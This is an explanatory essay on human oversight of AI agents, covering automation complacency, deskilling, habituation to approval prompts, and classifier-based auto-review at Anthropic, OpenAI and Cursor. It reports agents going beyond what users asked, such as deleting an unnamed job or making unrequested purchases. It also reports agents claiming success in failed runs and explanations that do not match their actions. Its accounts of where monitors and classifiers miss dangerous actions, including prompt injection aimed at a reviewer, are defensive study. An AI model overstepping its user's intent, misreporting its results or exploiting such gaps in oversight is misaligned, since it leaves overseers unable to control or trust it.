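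Within about an hour of leaving port, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one and the ship's speed and heading. This method ignored wind and current, so the error grew as the ship sailed. The receiver showed the change only in small letters on its display. It kept sending positions to the autopilot, which treated them as satellite positions and steered by them until the ship ran aground the following night.

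The officers regularly checked the ship's position by plotting it on a chart. It always matched the planned route because the plotted position and the autopilot's steering both relied on the same GPS receiver. The ship also had Loran-C, a separate system that used radio signals from stations on land. Comparing the GPS and Loran-C positions would have shown the error, but the officers treated Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS stopped working, and the GPS appeared to be working.

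They did have one piece of independent evidence, a radar echo about where a buoy should have been. An officer took it for that buoy, but it was probably a different one that marked a wreck. In Endsley's terms, the officer had seen the echo but misunderstood what it meant. An independent check may be of little benefit to someone who expects it to confirm what they already believe.

The value of a check depends heavily on whether it uses independent information. Suppose that one payment in 40 goes to the wrong supplier. If the bookkeeper compares the accounting system with the bank and the two agree, the chance that the payment is wrong is still one in 40, since they would agree either way. Now suppose that the bookkeeper compares the original invoice with the bank and that this catches 90% of wrong payees. If those two agree, the chance of an error is

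(0.025 × 0.1) ÷ (0.025 × 0.1 + 0.975) ≈ 0.0026

or about one in 390, assuming that correct payments always pass.

*On Your Watch* argues that automation, besides replacing human work, creates new ways to make errors, delays their consequences and postpones the chance to notice them. On a ship steered by hand, officers who fixed their position from landmarks, soundings or radio signals would have had many chances to notice a drift. The accident shows that trained people can check regularly for more than a day and still miss an error that one different comparison would have revealed. A single accident can't show how often this happens, or whether ships are safer overall with GPS.

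### Losing the skill itself

Situation awareness and skill can fail separately. A bookkeeper back from two weeks of leave still knows how to trace a payment but doesn't know what happened while they were away, which half an hour of reading might fix. A new employee who read every message in those two weeks may know what happened but not how to trace a payment, which takes practice to learn.

Bainbridge distinguished between manual and cognitive skills. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Because manual skills fade without use, an operator who has only watched for a long time may become inexperienced again. The extra corrections add work when the operator has to take over, and the operator may not be able to tell whether a strange response comes from a fault in the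 plant or from their own poor control.

Office work involves little manual skill, but the second difficulty still applies. If a bookkeeper who hasn't used the bank's portal for a year sees an unexpected balance, they may not know whether the agent made a mistake or they misread the screen.

The cognitive skills are a greater concern. The more often people use knowledge, the more easily they can recall it. Bainbridge added that operators develop a working knowledge of a process only by using what they know and seeing the results, so classroom lessons can't fully replace experience. For supplier payments, this means knowing which firms have similar names, which ones often send duplicate invoices, and which managers ask for a payment to be held back. The people who did the work probably never wrote much of this down, because they had no need to.

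A company may not notice the loss for years. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Suppose that an agent starts handling all of a company's payments and a fifth of the accounts department is replaced every year. After five years, only about a third of the staff (0.8 to the power of 5) will ever have paid the company's invoices themselves. Good oversight in the first year or two would show only that people who used to do the work can oversee the agent.

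Some of these losses don't matter. Nobody needs to remember the bank portal's menus if the bank can explain them over the phone, and few people regret no longer adding up columns of figures by hand. But people do need the skills to recognise a wrong result and work out where it came from. A company could decide which skills those are before it stops using them, although Bainbridge pointed out that training has limits. Instructors can't simulate faults nobody has thought of, and it is odd to train people to follow written procedures and then rely on them to think for themselves when the procedures don't cover a problem. Operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Giving people some of the tasks back from time to time might help.

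People may also dislike what remains of the job. A job that consists only of monitoring is boring, carries a lot of responsibility, and gives people no chance to gain the skills that the responsibility requires. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual, which was against the rules but kept the operators in practice.

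### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that all of this now applies to AI agents. Human oversight is supposed to make agents safe, but in their view long use of AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight depends on. They summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer". This is a position paper that draws on existing research and reports no new experiment, so the strength of its argument depends on the evidence behind each step.

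The argument starts from the claim that people must oversee agents during a run, because agents can take damaging or irreversible actions and developers can't test every possible sequence of steps in advance. The overseer faces a fast stream of plans, tool calls and results, and has to judge each decision as an expert would while keeping the whole task in mind. People in that position take shortcuts. Because the agent does the demanding work, over time they also get less practice at weighing evidence and lose some of the knowledge they need to judge it, which beginners may never gain.

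Finally, if developers treat a user's approval as a sign in training that the agent did well, a tired user who approves anything fluent will teach the agent to write fluent explanations. Later versions may then produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop and point out that no developer has to intend it. It can arise whenever training rewards approval but the developer wants correct work that someone has examined.

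The evidence for these steps varies a good deal:

| Step in the argument | Main support | Does it come from agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Users face more prompts and material than they can review | Reports and studies of people using agents, many of them programmers | Yes |
| Users take shortcuts and lose touch with the work | Studies of experienced programmers using coding agents | Yes, for programming |
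| Long use weakens skill and critical thinking | Research on older automation, chatbots and other AI tools | Mostly by analogy |
| People with less skill miss more of an agent's errors | Research on taking over from automation, and one experiment with coding agents | Partly |
| Careless approvals train agents that are harder to oversee | Reasoning from studies of chatbots that flatter users | No, it is a prediction |

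The second row has some of the most direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review and found it hard to fix even simple problems. This is a loss of situation awareness much like the one in the older experiments, but it doesn't show that they had become worse programmers.

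For the third row, the paper cites work on "deskilling", reduced critical thinking and lower vigilance among people who use AI for a long time. It also cites early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have weaker connectivity between brain regions. This last finding gives the claim little support. Weaker connectivity may mean that people put less effort into a task when they have help. It doesn't show that they would be worse at finding an agent's mistakes a year later.

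The fourth row has more support than the position paper cites. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed silent defects far more often than beginners did. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but this suggests that skill helps people catch an agent's errors. The least certain part of the argument is therefore whether using agents reduces that skill, and by how much. In the same experiment, frequent users of agents did no better than occasional users. This could be because frequent use teaches people nothing about checking, or because it teaches them something while their other skills decline.

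The feedback loop is plausible but depends on how developers train their models. Careless approvals will distort the training if developers count every approval as a success, but the loop is much weaker if they judge results against independent evidence, such as whether the right supplier was paid. Mitchell and colleagues mention a shift towards training with feedback from AI systems. They take this as a reason not to rely on human feedback to correct the problem, but it would also mean that tired users have less influence on the next model.

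The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts and expects the person to authorise a plan with many steps. They add that agents are changing faster than research on human thinking can follow. These points give good reason to expect that adapting to agents will be harder, though they don't show that people will fail. Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but argue that people need skill and attention to use an explanation, and that a wrong one can mislead them.

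The slogan also needs qualifying. In Bainbridge's account, operators lose skill because they stop doing the task, so overseeing is harmful mainly when it involves too little of the task to keep them in practice. A bookkeeper who opens all 40 invoices and compares each one with the bank still practises part of the old job, unlike one who clicks "approve" 40 times, and will probably learn that there are two Oskells. A direct test of the argument would assign similar bookkeepers to work by hand, to check an agent's work closely or to approve it quickly, and after a year give them all the same invoices with hidden errors and no agent to help.

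## Approving actions one at a time

Approval prompts, like the ones the bookkeeper answers by clicking "approve" 40 times, are one of the most common safeguards in AI agents. The action can't go ahead until a person allows it, but this only works if the prompt contains the information that would reveal a mistake and the person is still reading.

### What a prompt contains

An agent acts by making tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "send payment" with a payee and an amount. A program around the agent compares each call with a set of permissions. It runs calls that the user or developer has already allowed and refuses forbidden ones. For any other call, it pauses and shows the user a short description, usually with buttons to allow the action once, allow it always or deny it. The agent then continues or tries something else.

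In the invoice run, one prompt might read "Pay $1,840 to Oskell Print Supplies?" Nothing in it looks wrong, because the only sign of the error is in the mailbox. Each prompt describes one action in one system, so it can't reveal an error that shows only when two systems are compared. Confidential information can leak in the same way. Someone might allow an agent to read a contract and later allow it to email a supplier, without realising that the email quotes the contract.

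An approval prompt may not make clear what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with files, and found that the user's review, or the lack of one, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a user who approves the command "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code is in that file to run.

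Users can also be wrong about when they will get a prompt. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", an automatic reviewer sometimes approved an action, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. They found no permission settings for ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser. It opened Gmail freely, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed permission for that. They concluded that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they can neither see nor control.

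### Why people stop reading

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents and a survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people were describing their own habits. One interviewee complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

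Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something that keeps repeating. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it doesn't require a long session, and a person can become habituated to a prompt they see only a few times a day. Researchers have studied it for years with computer security warnings. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 22 people while they looked at warnings and ordinary software screens, many of them six times each. Activity in visual areas fell with each repetition. Some other areas responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screens, but their response faded about as much for both.

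Experiments on behaviour support the finding of weaker brain activity, which doesn't by itself prove that people will click the wrong button. In *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), students installed apps on their own phones over three weeks and decided whether to accept the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings much less as the weeks passed, but the decline was slower for students whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

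In another experiment, online workers dismissed the same dialog box as many times as they could, until its text changed and told them to click "No". Only 14% clicked "No" the first time the new text appeared. Among workers who had to type out the text before they could continue, 73% did.

Habituation also spreads from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* found that people who had got used to a frequent notification unrelated to security paid less attention to a security warning they saw only once. This is a particular problem when an agent works in several applications. If a request to read a calendar looks much like a request to send money, approving calendar requests gets the bookkeeper into the habit of clicking through payments too.

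### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a large test of how well people catch dangerous actions in approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

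Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
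|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person review commands alongside the classifier, and stopping any command that either rejected, would have raised the number stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). People refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they would have refused about 16 if they and the classifier missed commands for unrelated reasons. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too, so the person was not a very independent check.

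People also refused the dangerous commands less often later in a session, about 17% of the time early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This looks like habituation, although Anthropic did not report whether the command's timing was randomized. If it wasn't, some of the decline may have occurred because people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach 50. Habituation during the session can't be the main reason for the low overall refusal rate, because even early on about five in six people approved the command. Perhaps they had learned to ignore such prompts before the study, didn't understand the command, or didn't think it mattered in a test environment.

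Anthropic also reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a careful reviewer would do the same if 97% of the actions were fine. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, although a plan gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some time either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only show that the user is tired of being asked.

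### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test, and it has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption. It says business customers who use the automatic mode produce about 25% more code changes.

The testers had no project of their own to lose. Someone whose own customer database was at risk might have read the prompt more carefully and would have known better which files mattered. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what a bookkeeper would catch when handling their employer's money. Yet even if people in real work caught five times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 68%, compared with 89% for the classifier.

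The test also used obvious dangers of the kind a classifier is built to recognise, so it shows little about an otherwise ordinary payment to the wrong firm.

Anthropic's second comparison is weaker. Anthropic took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how harmful the agent's actions were and how clearly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If, for example, they flagged 1% of all manual sessions and 3% of all automatic ones, the serious cases they found would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones, and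 the automatic mode would look slightly worse.

The day after Anthropic published its results, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that automatic review was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the agent in material it reads.

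### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that immediately allows actions that only read or search. It also allows edits inside the project's folder, which the user can review and undo later. Most other actions go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

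The classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one blocked. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second pass reduced the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also let through some dangerous actions that the first pass had caught. The two stages together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

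When the classifier blocks an action, the agent first gets an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task. The agent may find one or ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system goes back to showing the user approval prompts. Many users will therefore see very few prompts, and some of those will come after the classifier has already blocked several of the agent's actions.

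One of Anthropic's examples resembles the Oskell payment. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched for jobs on a shared system, picked the closest match by name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block this because the user never named that job, and it might belong to someone else. But it would probably allow the Oskell payment, because the user asked for the month's invoices to go out and the classifier never receives the invoice, so it can't compare the two names. Anthropic accepts this limitation. Similarly, if an agent gives a job number that the user didn't mention, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a search or made it up. A classifier therefore fixes the problem of tired users, but it can lack the same information as the prompt it replaces.

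OpenAI has built a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and manual approval would have required a prompt for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of those and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the rejected cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far, but Trębacz and colleagues say that testers also misled it and that it should not be treated as a guarantee.

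According to OpenAI, in addition to code, the reviewer handles access to new websites and calls to other applications that would otherwise need a person's approval. But OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that requests for computer use, which means using an application through its screen, still go directly to the user.

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in agents, and its classifier can open files before it decides. Gomes and McPeak point out in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that nobody can judge a command that runs a script without knowing what is in the script. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. A classifier that could also open the mailbox might detect that the Oskell names differ. But an attacker could then try to influence it by sending an invoice with hidden instructions, which is the risk that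 Anthropic's design avoids.

### Which actions should still need a person

Few experiments have used everyday tasks to test whether people answer the remaining prompts more carefully when a classifier handles the routine actions. One that did, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), gives little support for the idea. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that worked with email, travel bookings, files and a bank account. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

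Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested ones. A second group had to decide on only ten actions, because a model had already approved the other eight. All seven unrequested actions were among those ten, yet this group blocked 53.9% of them. A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. For each category they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, mostly because they approved them when prompted. All three groups reported feeling in control.

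Yan's participants had no money or data at stake, and people sometimes welcome an action they didn't request. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight. The third group's results are hard to interpret because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its prompts, so only the more permissive participants answered them. Still, all three groups stopped a much larger share of the actions than Anthropic's testers did. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but Yan's short sessions and plain-language prompts, which gave the amount or the recipient, may have contributed to the difference.

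The case for asking a person therefore rests mainly on how much one mistake costs, since people aren't good at answering prompts. Yan's first group spent about eight seconds on each action, or about 7 cents at the bookkeeper's wage of $1 for two minutes. Suppose the agent gets one action in 1,000 wrong and the bookkeeper catches 17% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions. A prompt before a $1,840 payment that the company can't recover then saves 31 cents on average (0.001 × 0.17 × $1,840). A prompt before a calendar change that would cost $5 to fix saves less than a tenth of a cent.

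The calendar prompts also make the payment prompt less useful. If answering dozens of them reduces the bookkeeper's detection rate from 17% to 5%, the payment prompt saves only 9 cents, barely more than it costs. This is a good reason to remove routine prompts even for someone who doesn't mind clicking.

People may also have information that is unavailable to any classifier. If the purchasing manager has agreed by phone to hold back a payment, an approval prompt gives someone who knows about the call a last chance to stop the payment.

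The developers of automatic review still treat riskier actions differently. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and OpenAI describes its own policy for Codex as letting developers move quickly on low-risk actions while making higher-risk ones explicit. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of practitioners said they already look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

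A company that requires approval for only a few actions has to decide which ones, and a fixed rule is more predictable than a model's judgment. Requiring approval for every payment to a new supplier would be sensible but would not have caught the Oskell error, because the company had paid Oskell Print Supplies before. Requiring it for every payment above $1,000 would have produced a prompt for that payment. With only a few such prompts a month, the company could also make them slower to answer, for example by having the bookkeeper type the supplier's name as it appears on the invoice. The bookkeeper would then have to open the invoice, and the typed name would not match the one on the payment.

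## Approving a plan and watching the agent work

Typing the supplier's name would make one check more thorough, but the bookkeeper would still judge payments one at a time. Two other kinds of oversight cover more of the run. In plan review, a person reads the agent's proposed steps and changes them if necessary before the agent acts. In live monitoring, a person follows the run on screen and can pause the agent or take over. A plan shows how the agent will use all four systems together, and someone watching the run sees the invoice and the payment form within a minute or two of each other.

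### Planning and taking over in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is a research agent from Microsoft that works mostly in a web browser. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), its users can edit the plan before the agent starts, take over the browser at any point, and approve consequential actions. Editing the plan is called co-planning, in which the agent drafts a list of steps and the user changes it until they are satisfied. Taking over the browser is part of co-tasking, in which the user and the agent share the work and the user can hand control back.

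The third uses what *Magentic-UI* (2025) calls an action guard. The developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent scrolls a page without asking, since scrolling is never irreversible, but always asks before it uploads a file. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model assesses each proposed click to determine whether the user needs to approve it. If the company pays its suppliers by uploading one file to the bank, the bookkeeper will always get a prompt. If the agent instead fills in 40 payment forms and clicks "submit" on each, whether the bookkeeper gets a prompt depends on the model's assessment.

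*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, points out that if an agent asks only after taking an irreversible action, the user has been notified but has no control. It adds that people need to be able not only to refuse, but also to inspect the evidence, change the plan, pause the run, withdraw the agent's logins and return to a safe state. Returning to a safe state is often the hardest. A bookkeeper who pauses the invoice run after the 23rd payment still has 17 suppliers to pay, and has to find out which ones before doing anything else.

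### What the invoice plan would show

Suppose the agent proposes this plan:

1. Find this month's supplier invoices in the mailbox.
2. Search the accounting system for each supplier by name, and match the invoice to an open order.
3. Mark the matched invoices as paid.
4. Enter the payments in the bank's portal, using the bank details on each supplier's record.
5. Post the number of payments and the total in the chat.

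A careful reader could find several faults in the plan. Step 3 comes too early. If the bank logs the agent out partway through step 4, the accounting system will list payments that nobody made. Step 2 identifies suppliers by name and doesn't cover what to do if two match. The plan also pays every invoice, including the one the purchasing manager agreed by phone to hold back. Each fault takes a line or two to fix, and the corrected steps then apply to all 40 invoices.

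The Oskell error isn't in the plan, because the agent hasn't yet searched for "Oskell Print". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone approving a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error in an argument, which is a value the agent passes to a tool, such as supplier number 2217. A bookkeeper who knows about the two Oskells might add "if more than one supplier matches, stop and ask", but one who doesn't may well see nothing wrong with step 2.

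| Error | When reading the plan | When watching the run |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices marked as paid before the bank confirms | Visible in the order of the steps | Visible, but easy to overlook unless the run stops partway |
| Payment of an invoice on hold | Visible to someone who knows about the phone call | Visible to the same person when that invoice comes up |
| Wrong Oskell chosen | Only the missing rule is visible | Visible for a few seconds in the search results |
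| Supplier's bank details change after the agent has read them | Not visible | Visible only if someone opens the record again |

The last row shows a known weakness of agents. In one set of tests in *EnvOS* (2026), some of the data changed without notice after the agent had read it. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5, failed all ten runs, but it passed all ten matching runs in which the review step displayed the current data again before the agent committed. Nobody can predict such a change when writing a plan, but the plan can include a step to reopen the supplier's record just before paying.

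*CURA* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much anyone could predict before a run. It describes a monitoring program for computer-use agents, tested on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks. Using evidence from the planning stage, the program's risk scores had an AUROC of 0.74. This means that in a random pair of one failed run and one successful run, the failed run would have the higher risk score about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Evidence from planning therefore helps predict which runs will fail, but much becomes clear only during the run. A person who knows the suppliers might do better than this program, or worse if they skim the plan.

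### Whether plan review helps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He et al., 2025) studied the effect of involving users in an agent's planning and in its execution. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. Agents worked well when the plan was good and users took part in the execution where necessary. But people easily misjudged how far to trust an agent when its plan merely seemed plausible. The invoice plan above would probably seem plausible to most people, since it's close to what a clerk would do.

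In April 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues directly compared four oversight strategies in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, with 48 people supervising agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and in how closely the person stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's ability to stop the problematic actions that did occur did not improve as much.

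This makes sense if a plan works mainly by changing what the agent does. A rule to stop when two suppliers match still applies while the bookkeeper is on the phone. Someone has to notice a bad action to stop it, and reading a plan an hour earlier may not help much with that. Chen and colleagues also found that whether people intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgment. The Oskell payment would not seem to need it, because on screen it looks like the 39 correct ones.

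Even so, preventing problems can help a lot. Suppose an agent takes ten problematic actions in every 100 tasks and its user stops 40% of them, so six get through. If a plan halves the number of problematic actions and the user still stops 40%, three get through. Without a plan, the user would have to stop 70% to get the same result. These numbers are invented, and a study of 48 people could easily miss a modest improvement in stopping bad actions. But the example shows why a company might gain more by spending half an hour improving a plan than by telling its staff to watch more closely.

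People also seem to want a preview for its own sake. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students did five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Students regretted delegating when the agent acted without a preview, even if they rated the result a success. Emailing a professor brought the lowest trust (3.10 out of 5) and the strongest wish for the agent to ask first (4.65 out of 5). Checking a final assignment before submission had higher stakes but did not cause this reaction, perhaps because the students could verify the result themselves. The researchers suggest that people grow wary when an action is both irreversible and visible to others. If so, they may worry too little about a wrong payment, which is hard to reverse but nobody else sees for weeks.

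A preview protects people only if they read it critically. Many users of Claude Code seem to do so, since they reject 39% of its plans.

### Watching the run

Someone watching the invoice run could see both Oskells in the search results. Suppose the agent takes 90 seconds over each of the 40 invoices, so the run lasts an hour, and the two names are on screen for five seconds. At the bookkeeper's wage of $1 for two minutes, watching the whole run costs $30, while comparing every invoice with the bank records afterwards costs $40. Watching is a little cheaper and could stop the payment before the money leaves, but the bookkeeper has to be looking at the right part of the screen during those five seconds.

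Some agents have required a person to be present. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the "watch mode" of Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, which required active human supervision on sensitive sites such as email. Such a rule can keep someone at the screen but can't ensure that they take in what they see. Mitchell and colleagues accept that watching can help users spot mistakes early, but argue that they often can't keep up.

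A watcher can't rely on the agent to report trouble either. In the tests described in *CURA*, agents claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed runs and did not declare failure in any of them. *CURA* found no evidence that the agents were deceiving anyone on purpose.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested human supervision of an agent on websites designed to manipulate visitors. Each site contained one of 16 tricks, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data or an extra item added to the shopping cart. The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised the agent Operator on eight others by watching a recording. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

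People avoided ten of the 16 tricks more often when supervising the agent than when working alone. They did worse on two, and everyone avoided the other four in both conditions. On average, avoidance rose from 72% when working alone to 85% when supervising. Some of the largest gains were on pre-ticked boxes, from 33% to 80%, and confusingly worded questions, from 46% to 82%.

But much of this success came from the agent. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervised tasks came out right 98% of the time on average for those 11 tricks, but only 54% of the time for the other five. That was still better than the 33% people managed alone, but each of these figures comes from about a dozen people or fewer. Supervision looks much less reliable when the result depends on the person's judgment.

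Participants often protected themselves by giving up on a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Giving up has no consequences in an experiment, but a bookkeeper who abandons an invoice run still has 40 suppliers to pay.

Supervising also narrowed their attention. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, people said no 66% of the time after supervising and 59% of the time after working alone. The difference is small, but it suggests how someone watching the agent could look only at the firm it selects and miss the Oskell error, even with both names on screen, because the evidence is in the line the agent didn't click.

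### How much of the agent's reasoning to show

The supervisors in this experiment saw what Operator did but not why, and 13 of the 22 said they had to guess its reasons. Eight said they often missed actions while switching between the agent's written steps and the web page. Showing the reasons would reduce the guessing but give supervisors more to read. Several practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they skipped or gave up on the reasoning their agents displayed because it was too long or took too much attention.

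An experiment for the US Army, published by Wright and colleagues in 2016, suggests that people oversee an agent less well when it shows them too little or too much of its reasoning. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated area while watching for threats and answering messages. A route-planning agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, about a third of which were wrong. One group saw only the suggestions, a second also saw the reason for each one, and a third saw the reason and the age of the underlying report. People who saw the reason accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw none, but those who also saw the report's age did worse than those who saw the reason alone.

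The researchers thought the extra information, the age of each report, was ambiguous. It was relevant to whether a report was still true, but participants had to decide for themselves what a six-hour-old report meant, and going along with RoboLeader was easier. RoboLeader was also wrong far more often than most people would tolerate in an office agent, so its users had frequent reminders to think about its reasons.

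For the invoices, the useful reasoning would fit on one line: "Two suppliers match 'Oskell Print'. Chose Oskell Print Supplies because it has an open order for at least $1,840." A bookkeeper who read that would probably open the invoice, but it would be much easier to miss among 40 paragraphs that each explain a match, give a confidence score and list the fields the agent read. The agent could instead be set to show its reasons only when it has to choose between two suppliers, which would work only if it recognised that it was making a choice. The explanation may also be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove its actions.

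### When people step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected 400 web tasks that people did together with an agent. Twenty people each did ten tasks the researchers chose and ten of their own. On the researchers' tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. On the tasks people chose themselves, the agent took 6.1 and the person 0.9.

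They stepped in for three main reasons. The first was to correct a mistake or free an agent stuck in a loop. The second was that the agent's choice didn't match what they wanted, often because they hadn't mentioned that preference. For example, some people realised they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one. The third was that a page was too difficult for the agent, or that they feared a mistake they couldn't undo. Watching the agent lets people act on preferences they discover along the way, which they couldn't have included when reviewing the plan.

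Users also had consistent habits. Some rarely intervened, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, some often alternated with the agent, and some made short corrections early and then handed control back.

Guo and colleagues used these records to train models that predict when a user will step in, so that an agent can pause at those moments. Predictions improved by more than 60% over those of untrained models, and users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. Such a model learns when people intervene, which may not be when they should. If bookkeepers always let the agent choose between suppliers with similar names, the model will predict no intervention there, and the agent will not pause.

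Programmers, who have used agents the longest, spread their oversight over more stages. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and identified four forms of oversight: setting rules and limits before giving the agent a task, planning the task with it, monitoring it as it worked, and reviewing the result. Monitoring seems to have been the most casual, as most developers glanced at the agent's logs and seldom examined its reasoning unless something prompted them to. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ. However, the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed also adjusted how closely they watched according to the task's risk and complexity,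 their trust in the agent and the time they had.

### Do experienced users check better or check less?

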